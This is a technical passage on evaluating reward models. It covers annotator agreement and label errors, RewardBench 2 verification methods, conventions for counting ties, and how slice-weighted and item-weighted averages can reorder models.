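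Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of *e* when there are no expert labels. Two independent annotators who are each right with probability *r* agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². The 72% agreement among Stiennon's summary labellers gives *r* = 0.83, so a reward model that always knew the better summary would match one labeller about 83% of the time. A model that scores 70% on such labels therefore has more room to improve than the agreement rate suggests. *TripScore* (2025), which evaluates travel plans, applies the same idea to three possible verdicts. It estimates a ceiling of 83.9% from human agreement of 71.7%, and converts the model's 60.3% agreement with people into an estimated 68.9% agreement with the truth. These estimates are too optimistic if the annotators share a bias, because shared mistakes also count as agreement.

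A reward model can exceed the ceiling by reproducing errors in the labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from exam design to find suspect items in benchmarks. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One leading reward model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. The most likely explanations are that the model was trained on those benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them.

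Counting wrong labels is a matter of judgement. The audit in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 comparisons in the test split of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of them as errors. The count fell to 118 when at least two of three models had to confirm the error, and to 38 when all three had to.

### Label verification in RewardBench 2

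Malik and colleagues used a different combination of methods in each of the six domains of RewardBench 2:

| Domain | Prompts | How the label comes about | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o marks each response accurate or inaccurate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet picks the most accurate of four, and the set stays only if the two agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program tests the constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence | People confirm that obeying it didn't spoil the response |
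| Math | 183 | The most common answer among many sampled solutions becomes the reference | People verify every set |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies a rubric for the type of request | People verify every set |
| Focus | 495 | The rejected responses answer a slightly altered prompt | People check the method, but not every set |
| Ties | 102 | The team writes right and wrong answers, with help from AI models | People verify the answers |

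Even an objective check like the program verifier needs some care. A response can satisfy the constraint and still be poor, so Malik and colleagues took all four responses to a prompt from the same source model to keep their general quality similar. They also dropped constraints that badly damaged the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. In math, differences in rounding and units caused errors in the automatic grading, so people checked everything.

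For the safety portion, the team left out several kinds of request where people disagree about what a model should do, including subjective and underspecified questions. This makes the remaining labels easier to defend, but the score doesn't measure performance on the omitted requests.

Factuality has the weakest labels of the six domains. The two judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, disagreed on about 30% of the sets. The team discarded those sets, and people only spot-checked the rest. The discarded sets probably include many of the subtlest errors, and Hossain's results suggest that judges from different companies can still miss the same errors. Accuracy on this domain is therefore best read as accuracy on errors that both judges could recognise.

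More recent benchmarks add further safeguards to judge-made labels. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) scores each candidate by the median of three judges' scores. A separate judge then compares the two candidates directly, and the benchmark keeps the pair only if this judge also prefers the higher-scoring one. None of the judges generated any of the candidates, which avoids judges favouring text from their own model family.

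Keeping the judges separate from the reward models under test is harder. For their research-report benchmark, Liu and colleagues took labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and had three annotators with PhDs rank the reports and discuss any differences until they agreed. Liu and colleagues note that, of the 19 models they tested, only GPT-4.1 helped produce the labels, and only some of them. But GPT-4.1 also ranked first on pairs, so its lead should be confirmed on labels it did not help produce.

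### What a unanimity filter removes

Keeping only unanimous comparisons usually raises a reward model's measured accuracy, because the labels are cleaner and the comparisons are easier. In the earlier example of three independent annotators, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 81.7% on all the majority labels and 88.8% on the unanimous ones. That seven-point gain would come entirely from cleaner labels, since every comparison in the example is equally hard. Real comparisons differ in difficulty, and those that split annotators tend to be ones that reward models also get wrong.

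*DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents ask permission at the right moments, reports enough detail to show the size of the effect. Its three annotators were unanimous on 79 of 156 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on 7. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the majority label in 73.4% of the resolved scenarios and 83.5% of the unanimous ones, so it matched only about 62% of the two-to-one labels. Keeping only the unanimous scenarios would have raised the score by ten points without any change to the model, but it would also have discarded 49% of the scenarios. Without that discard rate, readers could mistake the effect of a strict filter for strong reward models.

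Filters can be less obvious than requiring unanimity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). The scale has no zero, though annotators could declare neither response valid. The team recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and working software engineers for code, asked for a short written reason with every judgement, and banned the use of language models.

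Wang and colleagues then removed any comparison that at least one annotator had called invalid. For each remaining comparison, they kept the three votes closest to each other, dropped the comparison if those three still differed by more than 2, and rounded the average of the three. For example, if five people vote 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3, this method discards the last two votes and averages the others to 2.33, so the final label is 2, "response 2 is better", even though two of the five annotators preferred response 1.

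The resulting agreement is very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues credit their recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering. But the kappa covers only the votes kept after filtering, so it doesn't measure how much the original annotators agreed. The older HelpSteer2 data suggests how much filtering could raise the figure. Zhang and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.389 with all annotations included, while the filtered HelpSteer2-Preference set has 0.878. The two used different rating scales, so filtering explains only part of the gap.

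### Disagreement as noise and as difference

The case for filtering and averaging rests on the assumption that a dissenting vote is a mistake. Annotators do get tired, misread prompts and miss errors, and better instructions can reduce disagreement. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), revised guidelines raised the share of correctness judgements that were unanimous among three annotators from 61% to 75%, presumably without changing the annotators' values.

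The opposing view is that annotators would still disagree on many comparisons however much training they received, because people want different things. Zhang and colleagues tested this by reading comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators disagreed and sorting the apparent causes into ten categories. One disagreement can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
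|---|---|---|
| Task: the prompt is underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Style: verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Errors, the category closest to ordinary annotation mistakes, account for a minority of the disagreements in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference instead of random noise. For example, when someone asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift, some people prefer a 356-word response and others prefer a 53-word one. The percentages are rough because three of the researchers sorted only 50 comparisons from each dataset, with moderate agreement (kappa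 of about 0.6). A plausible reason for a split also doesn't prove that each annotator would vote the same way again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some votes record no stable preference.

Reward models' scores mostly don't reflect these splits. On HelpSteer2, one model trained on averaged ratings scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most of them called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie. On MultiPref, a language-model judge named a winner about as often in disputed comparisons (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%).

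Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response, so that it can represent divided opinion. Its accuracy on MultiPref was 66.4%, compared with 66.3% for a standard Bradley-Terry model. They then measured how often each model's scores would rank a strongly disputed comparison as more divisive than an agreed one. The new model's scores did so 61.5% of the time and the standard model's 45.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

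If the splits reflect real differences in taste, a majority label records only the larger group's taste. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. Dawid-Skene can make this worse because it can't distinguish careful annotators with minority views from careless ones, and gives both less weight.

One alternative is to base the label on what a particular user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) labels responses by whether they meet criteria specific to the person asking. Human raters gave the chosen responses about 4.9 out of 5 on those criteria and the rejected ones about 1.5, while rating the general quality of both as high. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy. But the main test didn't give the reward models the user's history, so they had little basis for predicting personal taste. The rejected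 responses were also slightly less helpful, a difference the models could use without knowing anything about the user.

Neither position fits every comparison. Averaging is sensible when an annotator votes for a response with a wrong date, because that vote is a mistake. But if an annotator prefers the shorter of two sound responses, a benchmark that counts the vote as a mistake rewards models for matching the majority's taste. One way to distinguish these cases is to clarify the instructions and ask again. If the split disappears, it was probably noise. If it persists, the comparison belongs in a soft-label test or a separate category. Zhang and colleagues would remove such comparisons from general benchmarks, which is reasonable for a test of correctness but would hide the disagreement in a test of preference.

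### What to publish with the labels

Individual votes, with an anonymous code for each annotator, are the most useful data a benchmark's makers can release. Other researchers can then apply a different rule or build soft labels, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) did with four public datasets that had kept several annotations per comparison. If privacy prevents this, the vote counts for each comparison are the next most useful.

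The makers should also state the full aggregation rule, including how it treats ties, and how many comparisons they removed at each step. They should report agreement on the votes before filtering. When one answer dominates, they should include a measure corrected for chance. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language-model judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether responses were faithful to their sources. But 86% of responses had the label "fully supported", so judges choosing labels at random in the same proportions would agree about 75% of the time.

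A report should give accuracy separately for each level of annotator agreement, with the number of comparisons at each level. With four annotators, it would give one accuracy for unanimous votes and another for three-to-one splits. Two-to-two splits have no majority label, so the reward model's average margin is more useful there. Low accuracy on unanimous comparisons is a clear fault in the reward model. On three-to-one splits, even a model that always matched the majority would disagree with a quarter of the annotators.

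## Counting ties

When four annotators split two to two, the comparison has no winner. This is a label tie, a reference judgement that neither response is better. A score tie happens when the reward model gives both responses the same score. Either kind can occur without the other, which makes four combinations:

| | Model scores one response higher | Model scores both the same |
|---|---|---|
| Label names a better response | Order is right (*C*) or wrong (*D*) | Score tie only (*S*) |
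| Label says neither is better | Label tie only (*L*) | Both tie, so model and label agree (*B*) |

Each letter is the number of comparisons of that type. Ordinary pairwise accuracy covers only the top row. Many test sets have nothing in the bottom row because their makers removed the label ties or told annotators to pick a winner.

### Four conventions for score ties

| Score ties are | Formula | What the convention rewards |
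|---|---|---|
| counted as wrong | *C* / (*C* + *D* + *S*) | Guessing instead of tying |
| given half credit | (*C* + *S*/2) / (*C* + *D* + *S*) | Neither, since a tie earns as much as an average guess |
| dropped | *C* / (*C* + *D*) | Tying on difficult comparisons |
| broken at random | (*C* + lucky guesses) / (*C* + *D* + *S*) | Neither on average, but the result varies between runs |

Suppose a reward model ranks 60 comparisons correctly and 20 incorrectly, and ties on the other 20. Its accuracy is 60% if ties count as wrong, 70% if they get half credit, and 75% if the tester drops them. Breaking the ties at random also gives 70% on average, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

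Two of these conventions are easy to exploit. If ties count as wrong, a developer can add a tiny random number to every score and expect to gain 10 points in this example. If the tester drops ties, the developer can round the scores so that pairs with close scores become ties and are excluded. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) demonstrated both tricks on automatic metrics for machine translation, which score translations much as reward models score responses. One metric, MaTESe, scores translations by the errors it finds and often gives tied scores. Breaking its ties at random raised its correlation with human scores from −0.46 to about 0.15 on a measure that penalises ties. Rounding the scores of another metric, Metric-X, to a few levels raised its correlation on a different measure, because the average excluded sentences whose translations all tied.

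A fifth convention, which nobody should choose but software can apply by accident, counts every tie as correct. This happens if the code tests whether the chosen response's score is "greater than or equal to" the rejected one's, or if it picks the first of two equal scores and the file always lists the chosen response first. A model that gives every response the same score then gets 100%.

### Coarse and fine scores

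A reward model with a scalar output layer computes a decimal number, and two different responses rarely get the same one. Low numerical precision can still cause some ties. In the common bfloat16 format, for example, numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart. A judge that writes a whole number from 1 to 10 produces more ties, because it has only ten possible scores and usually uses a few of them most.

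*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026) measured the difference on reward models for generated video. The benchmark has 8,000 pairs, 1,000 for each of eight kinds of change. Each pair contains an original video and a version made worse on purpose, for example by shuffling its segments or making its motion stutter, so the label follows from how the pair was made.

Two of the reward models, PickScore and VideoReward, each produced about 15,000 distinct scores for the benchmark's 15,047 videos, so they rarely tied. LiFT produced only ten distinct scores and gave 40% of the videos a score of 0.9. If its scores for the two videos in a pair were independent, it would tie on 25.8% of pairs. It tied on 61%, because the videos in a pair share a prompt and most of their content and so tend to get the same score. Text responses to the same prompt also have a lot in common, so a judge that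 gives text only a few distinct scores will probably tie more often than its overall distribution of scores suggests.

Asking for finer scores does not necessarily reduce ties. When Li and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-VL-8B score videos with a single digit, it tied on 47% to 54% of 200 sampled pairs. When they asked for a number between 0 and 1 with two decimals, it used only nine different values and still tied on 54%.

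Reading the judge's probabilities works better. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 10% to the digit 6, 60% to 7 and 30% to 8 for one video, and 20%, 70% and 10% for the other. It writes 7 both times, but the expected digits are 7.2 and 6.9. Using expected digits cut the tie rate below 1% for both Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4.1, which had tied on 17% to 20% of 60 sampled pairs. This method requires the judge's token probabilities, which some developers don't provide.

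### One benchmark under three conventions

Li and colleagues published accuracies both with ties counted as wrong and with ties dropped. The half-credit column below adds half of the published tie rate to the accuracy with ties counted as wrong. Ranks in brackets are among all nine reward models they tested.

| Reward model | Tie rate | Ties wrong | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
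| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1st) | 73.3% | 73.6% (1st) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2nd) | 69.7% | 69.7% (5th) |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% (5th) | 69.7% | 70.3% (3rd) |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% (6th) | 67.0% | 67.5% (7th) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7th) | 68.5% | 71.3% (2nd) |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% (8th) | 61.4% | 64.8% (8th) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9th) | 50.0% | 50.7% (9th) |

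Changing only how ties are counted moves VisionReward from seventh place to second. With half credit for ties, it is about a point behind PickScore, and this is probably the fairest comparison of the two. VisionReward is slightly more accurate on the pairs it doesn't tie, but it ties more often.

LiFT performs at chance, although its accuracy is only 19.5% when ties count as wrong. Under that rule, chance is 50% only for a model that never ties. LiFT ties on 61% of pairs, and a model that did so and chose at random on the other 39% would be right on half of those, or 19.5% of all pairs. The low figure therefore doesn't show that LiFT rates the damaged videos higher. With half credit for ties, its accuracy is 50.0%.

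The convention can also distort comparisons between tests. Li and colleagues counted ties as wrong and correlated the models' accuracy on shuffled videos with their accuracy on pairs where a weaker generator made the worse video. The correlation was 0.40 without the model LiFT and 0.79 with it. LiFT's ties lower its accuracy on both tests, so including it makes the two abilities look closely related.

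Li and colleagues count ties as wrong because a tie means the model failed to rank two videos that people can tell apart. Human raters agreed with the constructed label on 347 of 360 pairs, so few of the pairs are true ties. Counting ties as wrong is reasonable for testing perception, but the resulting accuracy doesn't show whether a model scored both videos the same or scored the worse one higher. On shuffled videos, VisionReward scores 27.7% with ties counted as wrong and 47.4% with ties dropped. It mostly fails to detect the shuffling, and has little or no tendency to score shuffled videos higher.

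### Averaging repeated scores

A judge that samples its answers can give the same response different scores on different runs, and averaging these produces finer scores. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained judges that read one response at a time, write a critique and give a score from 0.0 to 10.0. They gave ties half credit, since that is the expected accuracy if a coin toss breaks them. Their 32-billion-parameter judge had these results:

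| Scores averaged per response | Tie rate | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 79.6% |
| 8 | 0.47% | 81.4% |

Song and colleagues say that the high initial tie rate is one key reason averaging helps, but removing ties doesn't appear to explain the whole gain. A tie earns half credit, so turning one into a correct ranking gains half a comparison. Averaging eight scores removed ties on 7.7% of comparisons, so even if every one became a correct ranking, accuracy would rise by only 3.9 points, less than the actual rise of 4.2. If the tie rates and accuracies are averaged over the same benchmarks in the same way, averaging the scores must also have corrected some wrong rankings.

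The gain also takes more computation, because the judge has to write eight critiques of each response instead of one. A report should give the accuracy for the number of samples the developer will use. If the judge will score each response once during training, the relevant figures are 77.2% accuracy and an 8.2% tie rate.

### Giving credit for correctly predicted ties

Half credit settles the top row of the first table but ignores label ties. Removing them makes the test easier to score, but it also removes the chance to find out whether a reward model invents differences between equally good responses. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues used, the human scores tied on 53% of English-to-German pairs, mostly because neither translation had any errors. They proposed an accuracy that covers all four combinations:

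$$\text{accuracy with ties} = \frac{C+B}{C+D+S+L+B}$$

The scorer gets credit for ranking a pair correctly and for tying when the label is a tie. Everything else counts as wrong.

This is a problem for scorers with fine-grained outputs, which almost never tie. Metric-X scored 32.5% on the English-to-German data, while a dummy metric that gave every translation the same score got 53.4%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore added tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than a threshold *ε*. It tries every score difference in the data as the threshold and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. With calibration, Metric-X rose to 60.5% and ranked first. MaTESe, which already tied often, stayed at 58.2%.

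Here is the procedure on six invented pairs of responses, A and B:

| Pair | Label | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is better | +2.0 |
| 2 | tie | +0.1 |
| 3 | A is better | +0.2 |
| 4 | tie | −0.3 |
| 5 | tie | +0.4 |
| 6 | B is better | −0.9 |

| Threshold *ε* | Pairs treated as ties | Pairs judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1, 3, 6 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 67% |
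| 0.2 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 67% |
| 2.0 | all | 2, 4, 5 | 50% |

The best threshold is 0.4. With it, the model predicts all three label ties correctly but gets pair 3 wrong, which it had ranked correctly before. Accuracy rises and falls as the threshold increases, so a search that stopped at the first peak would choose 0.1.

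The 83% is inflated because it is the best of seven attempts on the same six pairs. Calibrating on the test set can never lower the score, and it guarantees that even a useless scorer does at least as well as one that always predicts a tie. In the translation data, calibration raised the accuracy of a metric called REUSE from 31.9% to 53.4%, the same as always predicting a tie.

Deutsch and colleagues calibrate the tie threshold on the test set and defend this as a fair way to compare metrics that tie at different rates. With about 120,000 pairs and a single threshold to fit, the overfitting is probably small. But a subset of a reward model benchmark may have only a hundred comparisons, and a developer who wants to use the threshold later has to know it before seeing the new labels. The tester should therefore fit the threshold on a development split and apply it unchanged to the final test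 split.

The development split also needs a similar share of label ties. Suppose different annotators judged the same six pairs and named B the winner in pair 4 and A in pair 5. A threshold of 0.1 would then be best, with 100% accuracy, while the old threshold of 0.4 would give 50%. Deutsch and colleagues found that for Chinese-to-English translations, a threshold chosen on 2021 data, where 23% of pairs were label ties, did not work well on 2022 data, where 41% were. For English-to-German translations, reusing a threshold across years changed accuracy by only about 2% in relative terms.

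A threshold also can't produce a consistent ranking of several responses. If *ε* is 1 and three responses score 1, 2 and 3, the middle one ties with both others, but those two don't tie with each other. This is harmless when marking pairs, but it makes the threshold poorly suited to choosing the best of several responses.

### What forced choices do to margins

Ties also matter during training. The Bradley-Terry model has no place for them, so developers usually make annotators choose or discard the comparisons they can't decide. Rao and Kupper extended the model in 1967 with a parameter *θ*, which is at least 1 and controls how readily people call a tie. For a margin *m* = *s_A* − *s_B*, the probability that A wins is

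$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+\theta e^{s_B}} = \sigma(m-\ln\theta)$$

The probability that B wins has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With *θ* = 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. Two equally good responses tie two-thirds of the time when *θ* = 5.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when people judge according to this model but have to name a winner anyway. They assume that annotators who see a tie pick at random. A's share of the votes is then its probability of winning plus half the probability of a tie, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes learns a smaller margin:

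$$\hat m = m + \ln\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-m}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-m}}$$

| True margin | Learned margin, *θ* = 2 | Learned margin, *θ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.15 |

Small margins shrink the most in proportion to their size. Margins never change sign, so with unlimited data the forced choices would not affect pairwise accuracy on clean labels, but they would affect anything that depends on the size of the margin, including a tie threshold. In a limited dataset, the random choices also add noise to training.

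Forcing annotators to choose between tied responses lowers the highest accuracy a reward model can reach on a test set, just as label errors do. If 20% of the comparisons are really ties and annotators pick at random, even a perfect reward model scores only 90%. The problem may be worse if the picks aren't random, because undecided annotators might share a habit, such as favouring longer responses, that a reward model would then learn as a real preference.

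Experiments suggest that training with ties helps, but the evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues had no human tie labels, so they used two language models to find ties among the more than 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF. Llama 3 70B found 847 and Qwen2 72B found 3,553, which shows how much the definition of a tie depends on the labeller. Separately, they trained a small DPO model with a correction for the shrunken margins, and its test accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.4% with *θ* = 5. They tried three values of *θ* and reported test accuracy for each, so the best figure is somewhat optimistic. A larger model trained with the correction won 55.8% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO according to one judge and 53.7% according to the other, but those win rates exclude ties.

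### Several correct answers in RewardBench 2

A benchmark can test how a reward model handles equally good answers without asking for exact ties or choosing a threshold. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 does this with prompts that have many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues combine two conditions into its score:

1. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one.
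2. The gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

These invented scores show the difference between the two conditions:

| Answer | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Red (correct) | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Green (correct) | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Violet (correct) | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap between lowest correct and highest wrong | 1.4 | 1.0 |
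| Spread among correct answers | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Both models meet condition 1 and would get full marks on ordinary accuracy. Only model X meets condition 2. A policy trained with model Y would gain 4 points by switching from "violet" to "red", but only 1 point by switching from "brown" to "violet". Training would therefore push it more strongly towards repeating one favourite answer than towards avoiding wrong ones.

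Condition 2 compares two gaps in the same model's scores for the same prompt, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect the result. Coarse scores aren't a disadvantage either, since a judge that gives every correct answer 9 and every wrong one 2 passes easily. In Malik and colleagues' published results, the best overall model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 on the Ties subset, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, a language-model judge, scored 90.6. Another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 67.2, so judges as a group have no clear advantage.

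### A policy to state in advance

The convention can move a model by five places, so testers should fix it before they see any scores. A reasonable default policy is:

- **Score ties get half credit.** If a system will choose at random between tied responses, this is exactly the share of correct choices to expect. A test of whether models can see an obvious difference may count ties as wrong, but should then give the chance level for each model's tie rate.
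- **Missing answers count as wrong.** They are failures to respond, not ties. Two of the models in IsoVRBench returned no judgement on 78 pairs.
- **Label ties get their own result.** The main accuracy covers comparisons with a named winner. Accuracy with ties appears beside it, using a threshold from the development split.
- **The scoring method is part of the result.** The report says whether scores are single outputs, expected digits or averages, and how many samples went into each average.
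- **Every slice has a tie rate.** With half-credit accuracy *H* and tie rate *t*, readers can work out the other conventions themselves. Accuracy with ties counted as wrong is *H* − *t*/2, and accuracy with ties dropped is (*H* − *t*/2) / (1 − *t*).

Tie rates are needed for each slice as well as overall, because ties tend to collect in particular slices. VisionReward's tie rate on IsoVRBench averaged 21%, but ranged from about 3% on pairs where a weaker generator had made the worse video from the same prompt to about 44% on pairs where the worse video stuttered. The rate for each kind of change can be calculated from the model's two published accuracies for it. VisionReward's 56.9% accuracy on stuttering videos with ties dropped is therefore based on only about 560 of the 1,000 pairs.

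## Task slices and the average that hides them

Accuracy can vary between parts of a test as much as tie rates do. A slice is the set of comparisons that share an attribute, such as a task or a subject. If a reward model does well on most slices, its overall accuracy can hide a slice where it fails.

QRM-Gemma-2-27B, an open reward model, averages 76.7 on RewardBench 2. It picks the right response on 95.8% of the safety prompts, but on only 37.2% of the prompts with a precise instruction, such as putting an emoji after every sentence. Guessing among the four responses would be right 25% of the time. A developer who chose the model for its average and used it to train a policy to follow such instructions would be relying on a model that picks a wrong response almost two times out of three.

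### Item weights and slice weights

Suppose a test has *K* slices, and slice *k* has *n_k* comparisons and an accuracy of *a_k*. There are two common averages:

$$A_{\text{item}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k a_k}{\sum_k n_k} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{slice}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k a_k$$

The item-weighted average counts every comparison equally, and the slice-weighted average (or macro-average) counts every slice equally. Malik and colleagues publish the slice-weighted average over the six domains of RewardBench 2. For their highest scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the two calculations are:

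$$A_{\text{slice}} = \frac{84.6+66.3+77.6+96.7+98.4+81.2}{6} = 84.1$$

$$A_{\text{item}} = \frac{475(84.6)+160(66.3)+183(77.6)+450(96.7)+495(98.4)+102(81.2)}{1865} = 88.7$$

The item-weighted figure is higher because the model's three best domains contain 76% of the prompts. Its worst, precise instruction following, has only 9% of the prompts but a sixth of the weight in the slice-weighted average. Here are both averages for six models, with the number of prompts in each domain:

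| Model | Focus (495) | Factuality (475) | Safety (450) | Math (183) | Precise instructions (160) | Ties (102) | Slice-weighted | Item-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 84.1 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 81.1 | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 96.4 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 77.0 | 50.0 | 72.9 | 78.4 | 84.4 |
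| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.4 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 70.0 | 37.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 90.3 | 74.1 | 96.4 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 86.2 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 | 81.1 |

The last column is approximate, because the Ties score depends on margins as well as accuracy.

Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 1.1 points when every slice counts equally, but trails it by 4.0 points when every prompt counts equally. The order changes because Gemini's big advantage is in math, a small slice, while Skywork's is in Focus, the largest.

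INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 both average 76.5, but Claude gets about 41 more factuality prompts right and INF-ORM gets about 31 more safety prompts right. Most developers would have a reason to prefer one of them, but the average doesn't show it.

Neither average is neutral. Item weights depend on how many comparisons the benchmark's makers managed to collect and verify. Slice weights depend on where they drew the boundaries, so splitting Math into algebra and geometry would double its influence. A developer who knows what the reward model will judge can use a third average, with each weight *w_k* set to the expected share of prompts of that kind:

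$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_k w_k a_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

In this invented example, the better model depends on the mix of tasks:

| Model | Chat | Code | 80% chat, 20% code | 50% chat, 50% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model A is ahead whenever chat makes up more than two-thirds of the prompts. If one model were more accurate on both tasks, it would be ahead with any mix. For example, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is more accurate than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in all six domains, so it has the higher average under any weighting of them.

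### Wrong answers in the six domains

The domains of RewardBench 2 differ in how Malik and colleagues obtained the wrong answers, as well as in subject.

| Domain | Share of prompts | Where the wrong answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 25% | Ordinary responses that contain errors, and responses from models told to make subtle errors |
| Precise instruction following | 9% | Ordinary responses that break the added constraint |
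| Math | 10% | Ordinary responses with a wrong final answer |
| Safety | 24% | Responses that comply with a request they should refuse |
| Focus | 27% | Responses to a slightly different prompt |
| Ties | 5% | Wrong answers written for the test |

These methods affect how hard each domain is. One Focus prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and one rejected response instead describes the bomb's effects on international relations after the war. A reward model can reject that response on topic alone. In precise instruction following, the four responses differ in little besides whether they meet the constraint.

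Skywork's scores of 98.4 on Focus and 66.3 on precise instructions therefore don't prove that it judges relevance better than constraints. The wrong answers in Focus may differ more from the right one. Comparing models within one domain is safer than comparing one model's scores across domains.

### What makes factual comparisons hard

A response with a factual error can be as fluent, relevant and detailed as a correct one. One RewardBench 2 prompt is about the differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. One rejected response describes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, and another gives Test innings a false time limit of 90 minutes. Each error takes up one clause of a long answer. A reward model has to detect that the clause is false and lower the score by enough to outweigh whatever the response does well.

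Reasoning for longer helps a judge less with knowledge than with code, because it can trace a program line by line but can't work out a date or a name that it never learned. Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised its accuracy from 83.3% to 100% on coding and from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge.

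Giving the judge a reference answer shows how many of its errors come from missing knowledge. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LegalRewardBench* on 1,331 comparisons of responses to Chinese legal tasks. With reference answers, GPT-5.2's accuracy on legal decisions, such as predicting a sentence, rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. Its accuracy on drafting legal documents rose less, from 77.4% to 83.5%, and GPT-4o's accuracy on drafting fell from 68.6% to 65.3%. A tester can run any factual slice with and without reference answers. If accuracy is much higher with them, the judge can compare responses but doesn't know enough about the subject. If accuracy stays low, more knowledge probably won't fix it.

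Accuracy also depends on the source of the errors. Malik and colleagues built trial versions of the Factuality domain with natural errors only, planted errors only, and both. Reward models were least accurate on the natural errors. This is probably because a model told to write something false changes a fact it has learned, and a reward model built on a similar model has learned that fact too. A natural error is usually one that the source model did not detect, so the reward model may have learned the same mistake. Planted errors can also be odd enough to stand out, as the bat-smacking bonus does.

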